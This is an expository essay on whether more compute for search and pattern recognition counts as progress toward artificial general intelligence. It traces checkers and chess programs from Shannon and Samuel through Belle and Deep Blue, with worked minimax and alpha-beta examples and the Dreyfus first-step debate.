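# Whether More Computing Power for Search and Pattern Recognition Is Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence

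## The two views and what each predicts

Between 1994 and 2016, computer programs overtook the best human players at four games. Chinook, from the University of Alberta, became world checkers champion in 1994, when its opponent Marion Tinsley withdrew because of illness. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat two former champions of the television quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. All four used a great deal of computing power to search through possible moves or answers, to find patterns in large collections of examples, or both. Since 2020, programs that learn from text have extended this approach to a growing range of intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether such results are progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do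 or learn the range of intellectual tasks that people can.

On the continuum view, generality comes in degrees, so each win was a step toward general intelligence and none was a threshold. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that every real-world intelligence, including a person's, has limits and solves some kinds of problem better than others. A machine therefore becomes more general by handling a wider range of tasks. The methods that won at games have also proved useful elsewhere. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), brute-force methods like Chinook's became productive in bioinformatics and optimization, while programs modelled on human thought had achieved less. People may also rely on something like pattern recognition. Children learn grammar and word meanings from exposure to speech, without a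 rulebook, and the same article describes this as closer to statistical inference than to deduction. A critic who objects that a machine "only" finds patterns therefore needs to explain what people do instead.

On the difference view, search and learning from data differ in kind from general intelligence, so no number of wins adds up to it. If a machine without general intelligence wins at chess, then chess does not require general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the belief in a continuum between narrow and general intelligence as the first of four fallacies, and notes that people hailed Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps along it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, because it assumes that current work leads to AI and then counts every improvement as progress toward it. His brother Stuart,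 an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. Better climbing gets the monkey higher, but reaching the moon requires something other than climbing. Hubert Dreyfus thought that what AI lacked was common sense.

Some versions of the difference view are stronger than others. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* revives Dreyfus's argument that computers are not "in the world" and concludes that AGI is impossible in principle. Mitchell claims less, treating it as an open question whether larger networks and more data could produce human-like understanding or whether something more fundamental is missing.

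The continuum view claims both that no win was a threshold and that the wins add up, but either claim could be true without the other. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts something close to the first claim and gives reasons to doubt the second. They argue that no capability threshold has special significance, but also that a far more competent version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, would still be unable to acquire new skills from experience without further training, and that fixing this would take new science. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds nearly the reverse. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, which places a threshold at the first large language models and credits learning from data with crossing it. Evidence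 against thresholds is therefore not evidence that wins add up. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* describes a gradual passage through the human range in chess and Go, but progress in those games could be just as gradual if it led no closer to AGI.

### Terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run a system, counted in operations. A program that examines a million positions at a thousand operations each uses a billion operations. Search means trying many possible moves, answers or programs and keeping whichever scores best. The checkers program Chinook searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. Since a search usually stops before the game ends, the program needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without playing it out. A very simple one for chess adds up the values of the remaining pieces, with nine points for a queen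 and one for a pawn. Programmers can write such a rule by hand, or a program can learn it. Pattern recognition means learning from examples to map inputs to outputs. By comparing matched French and English sentences, a translation program can learn that *chat* corresponds to *cat* without using a dictionary.

A narrow system performs one kind of task, and people must rebuild or retrain it for another; a spam filter cannot read postcodes. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), even a small change of context typically means people must reprogram or reconfigure such a system. Transfer means using what a system learned on one task to do another, as when a pianist takes up the organ. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* notes that AlphaGo's software could not master chess, although the same general approach probably could. Applying that approach to chess would be reuse of a method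 by its designers rather than transfer, because the program would have to learn chess from scratch.

### How the meaning of AGI shifted

The founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted to build human-like general intelligence, but the systems people actually used remained narrow for decades. The term AGI grew out of dissatisfaction with this. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin arrived at it independently around 2002, while looking for a book title. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested AGI instead. By Goertzel's account, "strong AI" was unsuitable because it already named a philosophical thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label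 for a chess player as good as Deep Blue.

*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) distinguished the new field by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Goertzel's loose definition, reproduced in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Legg and others later proposed formal definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter put the emphasis on work instead of learning, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

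That wording was too loose for a contract, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what happened. Press reports in 2024 described a test based on about $100 billion of profits. In October 2025 the companies gave responsibility for verification to an independent expert panel. Willison reads their April 2026 amendment to the agreement as the end of the clause.

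Every way of defining AGI has a known defect. AI Snake Oil sorts definitions by whether they refer to a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. Impact depends on laws and firms as much as on the system. Nobody can observe the relevant internals well, and a behavioural test encourages developers to build for the test. Toner explains in *The term AGI is almost useless* that these defects did little harm while AGI was far off, because it was enough to point in the general direction of a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Machine abilities then rose unevenly, so the best systems now satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. Had abilities risen evenly, systems might have satisfied all the definitions at about the same time.

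Forecasts for AGI can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

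### Three senses of progress

"Progress toward AGI" is ambiguous as well, and a win may be progress in one sense without being progress in another.

A technique may become part of a general system, which is the easiest sense of progress to satisfy. For example, AI Snake Oil points out that a language model that has to play chess can download and run a chess engine. But a general system might also use a pocket calculator, and few people would say that the calculator brought general intelligence much closer.

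In a more demanding sense of progress, whatever raised performance, which in this dispute is mostly compute, must also raise generality. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, separates generality, meaning how many tasks a system can do, from capability, meaning how well it does each. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. More compute makes a chess program better at chess. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word of a text is different, because doing it well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so training on this one narrow task leads to an open-ended set of abilities. Testing this claim requires measuring generality and capability separately. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) asks whether an agent that excels at one problem is more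 or less intelligent than one that does well at many, and anyone designing a single score for "intelligence" has to answer that question first.

Finally, a win might be used to estimate how far away artificial general intelligence is. That requires a scale of difficulty that covers both, and how hard people find a task has proved a poor scale. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. Mitchell traces such errors to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Computers reach adult level at checkers fairly easily, yet struggle to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. When DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed to charades as a game that is easy for people and much harder for a machine. Most of the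 work toward general intelligence may therefore remain even after a machine wins at a game that people find very hard.

### Five observations that separate the views

Defenders of either view can explain almost any single result. Those who see a continuum can blame a failure on too little compute, and those who see a difference in kind can say that a task a machine has mastered never required general intelligence. Musser notes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human in this way after every advance. An early program that cannot transfer what it learned to other tasks is compatible with both views, since it could be at the low end of a continuum. The views become testable when their defenders predict a trend over successive systems.

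| Observation | Continuum view predicts | Difference view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to other tasks | It grows as systems gain compute and data | It stays small, and each new kind of task needs fresh design or training |
| Performance on new problems | It drops a little, and by less with each generation | It drops sharply once problems stop resembling the training examples |
| Experience needed to learn | It falls toward the human amount | It stays far above the human amount even as scores rise |
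| Failure under small changes | It becomes rarer and more like human error | It persists, in forms that people do not show |
| What extra compute buys | Better scores and a wider range of tasks | Better scores on much the same range of tasks |

Transfer and performance on new problems are easy to confuse. A system shows transfer when learning one kind of task helps it learn another, for example if learning Go helps it learn chess faster. A new problem may belong to a familiar kind, such as an algebra question that nobody has set before. Mitchell regards the ability to use what one has learned in other contexts as part of what "learning" means in people. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC puzzles, makes it part of AGI, which he defines as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. Both transfer and performance on new problems are harder to test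 in a system trained on much of the internet, because an examiner can seldom be sure that a problem is new to it.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness gives most weight to experience. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn and reason much better. But people also start with an inheritance from evolution. Moravec held that the sensory and motor regions of the brain encode a billion years of experience of the world. How large the gap between people and machines looks depends on how much of that inheritance one counts as training, and there is no accepted way to count it.

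Failure under small changes may be a sign of shortcut learning, in which a system picks up a statistical association that gives correct answers on the training examples for the wrong reason. Changing a detail that a person would ignore may break the association, even if the system scored very well on the original test. Mitchell takes such errors as evidence that the networks of 2021 did not understand their data in the human sense. But rewording a question can also cause people to make mistakes, so a fair test gives them the altered version too.

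Chess programs improve steadily with more computing power, but this does not settle whether added compute is progress toward general intelligence. AI Impacts puts the gain at 30 to 60 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, for each doubling of hardware. By the standard rating formula, a program with twice the hardware should take about 54 to 59 percent of the points against its former self. AI Impacts also offers a very rough estimate that human brains gain about 300 points per doubling in size. If that is anywhere near right, it suggests that human chess play scales quite differently from search. The continuum view requires added compute to widen the range of tasks a system can handle, which chess ratings cannot measure.

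## Checkers and chess as the first tests, 1950 to 1978

Early researchers studied board games because they expected the methods to be useful elsewhere. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, conceded in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would act as a "wedge" for attacking bigger problems, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls and making logical deductions. Chess was convenient because its rules and goal are exact, and because it is difficult but not hopelessly so. People generally thought that playing it well required thinking, so Shannon believed a skilful chess machine would force us either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking". The continuum view leans toward the first response and the difference view toward the second.

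Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected much more, and soon. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) distinguished problems with a known method of solution from the ill-structured problems that managers mostly face. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has a vague goal and no procedure that guarantees a good result. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. When Simon gave the paper as a speech in Pittsburgh in November 1957, he said that computers could now use heuristics too, though he admitted that examples were still very few. They included a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and one that he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw to find proofs of mathematical theorems.

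On that basis, Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years. Computers would win the world chess championship (unless the rules barred them), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon also expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which reprints much of the speech, notes that the chess forecast took until 1997 to come true, on vastly more powerful computers, and that machines in 2020 were still far from matching the range of the mind. Simon and Newell had expected one line of research to produce both results. Chess came first by more than twenty years, so the championship was a poor guide to how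 close machines were to the mind's range.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon showed that this is impractical. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and about 40 moves by each side in a typical game, there are roughly 10^120 lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The program therefore has to stop early and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Shannon's sample function started from the usual values of the pieces, added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn. He gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate outweighed everything else.

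Choosing the move that could lead to the highest score would be a mistake, because the opponent also has a say. Suppose that a program has three possible moves, that its opponent has three possible replies to each, and that higher scores are better for the program:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Score after third reply | Score the program can count on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
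| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Move B leads to a 9 only if the opponent blunders. A competent opponent would choose the first reply and hold the program to 2. Because the opponent picks the reply, the program finds the lowest score in each row and then chooses the row whose lowest score is highest, which is A. This procedure is called minimax. To look further ahead, the program starts from the final positions and works backward, taking the minimum on the opponent's turns and the maximum on its own.

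Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer with less work. The program examines move A in full and finds it is worth 3. It then turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to a score of 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can drop B without looking at the other two replies. It drops C for the same reason, because C's first reply scores 1. The program chooses A after scoring five positions instead of nine.

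The saving grows quickly with depth. Suppose each chess position has 35 possible moves and the program looks four half-moves, or plies, ahead, where a half-move is one side's move. Full search has to score 35^4 positions, or about 1.5 million. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta pruning needs only 2,449. To prove that its chosen move guarantees a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of its own two turns, but it must consider all 35 replies at each of the opponent's two turns, which makes 35 × 35, or 1,225, final positions. To prove that nothing else does better, it must consider all 35 of its own moves at both of its turns, but needs only one good reply to each, which makes another 1,225. One line of play belongs to both sets, so the total is 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449.

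Real programs cannot always examine the best move first, so pruning saves them less work. If the program in the table had started with C and then tried B and A, it would have had to score all nine positions. Even so, pruning let one early checkers program look almost twice as far ahead, according to Daphne Koller and Alan Biermann's essay in the National Research Council's *Achieving Intelligence* (2004).

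Both procedures work in any two-player game where chance plays no part and both sides can see the whole board, so in that sense the method was fairly general from the start. The programs were still narrow, because a person had to supply the rules and an evaluation function for each new game.

### Searching everything or searching selectively

Shannon described two ways to use limited computing power. A type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions, so even at one microsecond per position the program would need more than 16 minutes to choose each move. It would also play badly, because it might stop searching in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, a count of the pieces shows White a queen ahead.

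A type B program examines fewer lines of play, but in more depth. It continues each line until the position is quiet, with no captures pending, and uses a rough test to decide which moves to explore. Shannon suggested giving priority to checks, captures and threats, because they leave the opponent few replies. The test can reject a good move, because a move that leaves a piece open to capture looks terrible but is sometimes the strongest one available.

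People clearly use something like the type B strategy. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in one of his experiments the master considered just 44 positions. Shannon preferred type B but did not want programmers simply to copy people. He wrote that a computer is fast and accurate but weak at recognizing situations, so it should calculate more than a person does.

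By the 1970s many programmers had concluded that selective search was the only sensible approach. According to the National Research Council essay, they boasted about how far ahead a program had looked to find a clever move. Then David Slate, Larry Atkin and others at Northwestern University entered the annual computer chess tournament with a program that searched every move to a fixed depth, and won. Other programmers attributed the win to luck until the approach had won several times. Koller and Biermann explain that a selective program occasionally misses something that a full search to the same depth would find, and one such mistake usually loses the game. The Chess Programming Wiki's article *Claude Shannon* adds that full search became the stronger method only once programs had enough processing power and more efficient algorithms.

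Full search had its own weakness, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a program is bound to lose its queen and the loss falls just within its search depth. The program may give up a rook to delay the loss beyond that depth, and then lose the queen anyway. A human player who knows the queen is lost has no reason to give up a rook as well. Deeper search pushes the horizon further away but does not remove it. More compute therefore makes the error rarer, as the continuum view predicts, but it remains a kind of error that people do not make, as the difference view predicts.

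The Northwestern result also undermined part of Shannon's case for chess. He had thought skilful play might count as evidence of thinking because people need to think to play well. But if a program can beat more human-like rivals by checking everything, a machine does not necessarily need judgment for a task that requires it of people.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, was more interested in machine learning than in winning at checkers. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described two ways to build a machine that learns. One was to start with a randomly connected network and train it by reward and punishment, which might eventually produce a general-purpose learner. He thought practical devices of this kind were a long way off. The other was to design a highly organized program that could learn only specific things. This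 was far more efficient, but someone would have to reprogram it for each new application. Samuel deliberately chose the second, narrower approach.

The program looked at least three half-moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the positions it reached and chose a move by minimax. This took about 30 seconds per move on an IBM 704 computer. Samuel then added two kinds of learning.

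In the simpler kind, the program stored every position that came up in play, along with the score from its look-ahead. If a search of three half-moves in a later game ended at a stored position, that position's score already took account of three further half-moves, so the program was in effect looking six ahead. It could then store the new starting position with this deeper score and build on that in another game. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to a theoretically won position, so the stored scores at first gave the program no basis for choosing a move that brought the win closer. Samuel fixed this by shrinking a score slightly for every half-move between the scored position and the current one, which made the program favour quick wins and slow defeats.

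The second kind of learning changed the evaluation function, which added up several measures of a position, each multiplied by a weight. The difference in the number of pieces mattered most, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men, and smaller terms measured positional advantages. To improve the weights, the program scored the same position both directly and by looking ahead and applying minimax. The look-ahead score was usually better because it took account of what could happen next, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to it. It got much of its practice playing against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed.

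After eight to ten hours of this, the program could play better than Samuel. But Samuel had supplied the list of measures and specified that having more pieces was better. He pointed out that with that one sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces. The program improved its play through experience but had no way to question the goal it was given.

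In 1962 Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls a "self-described" checkers master. Hubert Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) says the program beat a former Connecticut champion, presumably the same man. The win showed that a program could learn enough from experience to beat a capable opponent, and that a program can play better than the person who wrote it. But it was a single game, and the program's later record was mixed. According to the National Research Council essay, most competent players beat it easily. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that the improved version was still "unable to outplay checker masters". Experienced players complained that it had no sustained strategy, according to American Scientist.

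Samuel became more critical of the work. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he recalled that the stored positions had helped slowly but steadily, mainly in the opening and the endgame. Adjusting the weights had produced faster gains, especially in the middle game, and then stopped helping. A later, more elaborate evaluation scheme had looked promising until players below master level found its weaknesses and steered the program into them. Samuel called the program's improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the procedure had merit. He wrote that people also learn from experts who explain their reasoning, and that his program had never had such explanations.

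In this early case, extra experience improved scores within one game, but only up to a limit. This is weak evidence against the continuum view, since the limit may have come from the small number of measures the program could use. Samuel did not claim to be close to general intelligence, and the biographical article *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes him as realistic about how much remained to be done.

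### How chess masters remember positions

If masters examine only a few dozen positions, something must direct them to the right ones. In 1973 the psychologist William Chase and Herbert Simon, who had forecast a computer champion, published experiments on what that might be. They showed players a chess position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters placed far more pieces correctly than weaker players or beginners when the position came from a real game, but their advantage almost disappeared when the experimenters had scattered the pieces at random.

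Masters' advantage therefore comes from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, few of which appear on a random board, and not simply from better memory. Simon estimated that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns, according to Information Philosopher's *Herbert Simon*. Shannon had made a similar guess in 1950, writing that masters know hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, which guide their calculations.

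The memory test and de Groot's count of 44 positions are together good evidence that people play chess by a different method from a program that examines everything, although a memory test does not directly show how anyone chooses a move. This supports the difference view about search. It gives less support to the claim that learning from data is also different in kind, because recognizing thousands of patterns learned from experience is close to what this dispute calls pattern recognition. Programs that later learned Go by playing themselves relied on something similar.

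The random boards also show that human expertise can be narrow. Years of practice gave the master almost no advantage in remembering pieces placed at random. People may be general because they can learn many different skills, rather than because any one skill is broad. Neither the memory experiments nor the early programs tested that ability.

### The first-step objection

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, recalled in a passage that Dreyfus quotes that the first year of translation research had gone so well that many of those involved expected a working system very soon. They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel later coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a good start means the job is nearly finished.

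In his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus found the same pattern in game playing and problem solving. A chess program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board in 1956. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote one for the full board, which lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Dreyfus complained that the only improvement in nine years was that machines now played badly on a larger board. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, climbing a tree counts as progress toward the moon.

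Dreyfus also gave a reason why programs might get stuck. He argued that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, for example by noticing that a rook is undefended, and only then "counts out" the possible moves and replies. Computers could count out, but he thought zeroing in depended on a vague awareness of the whole board, which no one could break down into definite steps. Even "danger" was hard to define, because whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a checkmate is possible, and these in turn depend on which other pieces are in danger. Unless a programmer simplified the definition, which would make the play crude, the program would go round in circles. He therefore expected digital computers to manage only a small part of what good chess requires.

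In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had developed at MIT. The loss was embarrassing because Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. Mac Hack's win counts against his broader suggestion that crude definitions would keep computers from playing well, though it does not refute his statement about the programs of 1965. In January 1968, Seymour Papert of MIT circulated a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

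The success of full search in the 1970s was stronger evidence against that suggestion, because it showed that a program could play strong chess without zeroing in at all. Dreyfus had come close to seeing this possibility when he observed that programs without heuristics had matched or beaten those with them wherever anyone had compared the two. Newell, Shaw and Simon's heuristic theorem prover had proved 38 of 52 theorems in logic, while Hao Wang's program, without heuristics, proved all 52 in less than five minutes. But Dreyfus believed that chess had too many possible moves for the same thing to happen there.

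Dreyfus's mistake about chess does not weaken the first-step objection and may strengthen it. If chess had required zeroing in, a machine that mastered chess would have acquired an ability that people use in many other tasks. Since fast counting was enough, a win at chess is weaker evidence of ability at those tasks than either Dreyfus or Simon had supposed.

The objection is correct that a method's success on easy problems does not imply that more of the same will work on hard ones, because there may be an obstacle in between. Wins therefore need not add up to general intelligence, but the objection does not show that they fail to. Someone in a tree cannot tell from the height alone whether the moon is within reach. To argue that a method will fail, one has to identify the obstacle and give evidence that the method cannot get past it. The tree comparison is persuasive mainly because everyone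 already knows that trees do not reach the moon, whereas nobody had that kind of knowledge about AI.

Dreyfus sometimes claimed more than the objection supports. In 2012 he wrote that first-step thinking takes a successful last step for granted, and that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Both points are fair, but he then concluded that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible. A result can be evidence of progress without assuring success. It supports the continuum view to the extent that it is more likely under that view than under the difference view. Once full search had proved effective, strong machine chess was quite likely under either view, so it is weak evidence. A program that learned chess faster because it had first learned checkers would have been much stronger evidence, but nobody had built one.

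When Mitchell restated the objection in 2021, she also offered some evidence about the obstacle, which she takes to be a lack of common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists, failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on background knowledge that they had never put into the rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, but they also made unpredictable errors when a situation differed from their training data. Similar trouble in two very different methods is a better reason to suspect a real obstacle than the comparison with the tree. Mitchell leaves open whether larger networks and more data would overcome the obstacle.

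## Chinook and Deep Blue, 1979 to 2007

Once programs that searched every move had begun to win tournaments, programmers wanted to know how much strength each extra half-move of depth would add. Belle, a computer that could only play chess, was well suited to measuring this. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon started building it at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 its circuits examined 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and in 1982 the $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer.

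### Measuring the value of depth

In 1983, Belle became the first machine to reach master level, according to IEEE Spectrum, which describes the machine's three main parts. A move generator found the most valuable piece under attack and the least valuable piece attacking it. Trying such a capture early helps alpha-beta pruning. A board evaluator scored positions. A transposition table stored the results, so that Belle did not repeat its work when different move orders led to the same position. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that Mac Hack had kept a similar table in the 1960s. It also cites Belle's 1980 playoff win over Chaos, a selective program, as evidence that search depth can make up for missing knowledge.

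To isolate the effect of search depth, Ken Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against copies of itself that differed only in how far they looked ahead. The version that searched three half-moves scored 4 out of 20 against the version that searched four, which scored 5.5 against the version that searched five. Over five such matches, published in 1982, each extra half-move added an average of 246 Elo points. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 246 points higher scores about 80 percent. In a larger experiment, published in 1983, the gain was 217 points per half-move.

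Twenty games is a small sample. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) re-examined the early experiments and concluded that none had enough games per match to measure the differences reliably. By his method, a version that scores 80 percent over 20 games could have a true scoring rate of about 62 to 98 percent. Belle's first 100 games together are enough to show that depth helped a great deal, but too few to show whether the gain shrank as the search went deeper. Experimenters later found average gains of 195 to 232 points with four other programs, using at most 80 games per match.

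Self-play may also exaggerate the gain from deeper search, because the deeper version finds nearly everything its shallower copy finds, and more. A different opponent might have chess knowledge that both copies lack.

### Equal gains at exponential cost

An extra half-move multiplies the work. With about 35 legal moves in a position, perfect pruning cuts the cost of each further half-move to roughly the square root of 35, or about six times the compute. If each half-move also adds about 200 rating points, the costs and gains for a machine that starts at eight half-moves look like this:

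| Search depth in half-moves | Compute, relative to the start | Rating gained since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 200 |
| 10 | 36 | 400 |
| 11 | 216 | 600 |
| 12 | 1,296 | 800 |

Each time the compute is multiplied by six, the rating rises by the same number of points, so the rating plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. On these assumptions, multiplying the compute by ten adds about 257 points, and doubling it adds about 77.

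The real figures are close to this. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 rating points across chess programs from 1957 to 2019. (The lead author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's designer.) IBM's engineers had assumed a gain of 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

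The line cannot stay straight forever, because no program can do better than perfect play. Heinz looked for signs that it was flattening with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He played 14,650 games between versions that differed by one half-move in search depth, with at least 1,050 games in every match.

| Depths compared | Won by deeper version | Drawn | Lost by deeper version | Rating gain |
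|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

As depth increased, the deeper version won less and drew more, while its losses stayed about the same. Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the gains were smaller at greater depths, although he had tested only one program and wanted to see others tested. Deeper search still changed which moves programs chose. A program called Crafty switched to a new best move about 15 to 17 percent of the time at each depth from 9 to 14 half-moves. Presumably many of the new moves were better, but at greater depths fewer were better by enough to change the result.

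Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, had noted that the gains from searching deeper already shrank in checkers and Othello, while a chess program that searched one half-move deeper than its opponent still won about 80 percent of the points. They suspected that frequent errors and very long games were hiding the same effect in chess. Heinz doubted their evidence, but his own results support their expectation that the gains would shrink.

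These experiments isolate the effect of compute about as well as possible, since nothing else differed between the players. More compute reliably produced better chess, but the amount required grew exponentially and the gains eventually shrank.

### Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that one of his original goals for Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were about a thousand times faster. The version of Deep Blue that played Kasparov in 1997 had 480 custom chess chips attached to a general-purpose IBM computer with 30 nodes. The computer's processors searched the first several half-moves and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few half-moves and scored the final positions.

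*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) reports that each of the machine's 480 chips could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The whole machine was slower than the chips' combined speed because it could not keep all of them usefully busy. It searched about 200 million positions per second in quiet positions, the figure most accounts repeat, and about 100 million in positions with long sequences of forcing moves. Its average during the 1997 match was 126 million, counting only searches longer than a minute.

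That is nearly 800 times Belle's speed. Since each additional half-move takes about six times the compute, the increase should have added almost four half-moves to the search. Belle had searched about eight half-moves, and Deep Blue averaged about twelve in a three-minute search. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 half-moves could compete for the world title. His forecast rested on a measured trend within chess and was far better than Simon's ten-year prediction, but it gave no basis for predicting when machines would do anything else.

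Hsu's team relied on chess knowledge as well as speed. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov but lost the match four points to two. For the rematch the engineers redesigned the chip and treated its speed as secondary. They wanted it to take account of every consideration found in chess books, and they added others to deal with known weaknesses of computer players. The new evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features of a position, including ones related to king safety and rook placement. Each feature had a value, and the chip's circuits added up the values.

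The Deep Blue team tried some automatic methods for setting the values, but it created and tuned the great majority of the features and weights by hand, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Samuel's checkers program had adjusted its own weights decades earlier, so in this respect Deep Blue learned less from experience, even though it was the more powerful machine.

Deep Blue also combined Shannon's two strategies, searching every move to a minimum depth and then looking further along the lines that seemed to matter. One rule, called singular extension, applied when one move was much better than all the alternatives. For example, if White captures a queen and Black's only sensible reply is to recapture, counting the recapture toward the depth limit would waste part of the search. Deep Blue extended such lines, sometimes to more than 30 half-moves. This reduced the danger from the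 horizon effect without searching every line to the same depth.

Deep Blue often did not need to search at the start of a game. Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine checked each one in overnight runs. When a game left the book, Deep Blue could consult a database of 700,000 grandmaster games and favor moves that strong players had chosen often and with good results. For the endgame, it had databases of positions with five or fewer pieces.

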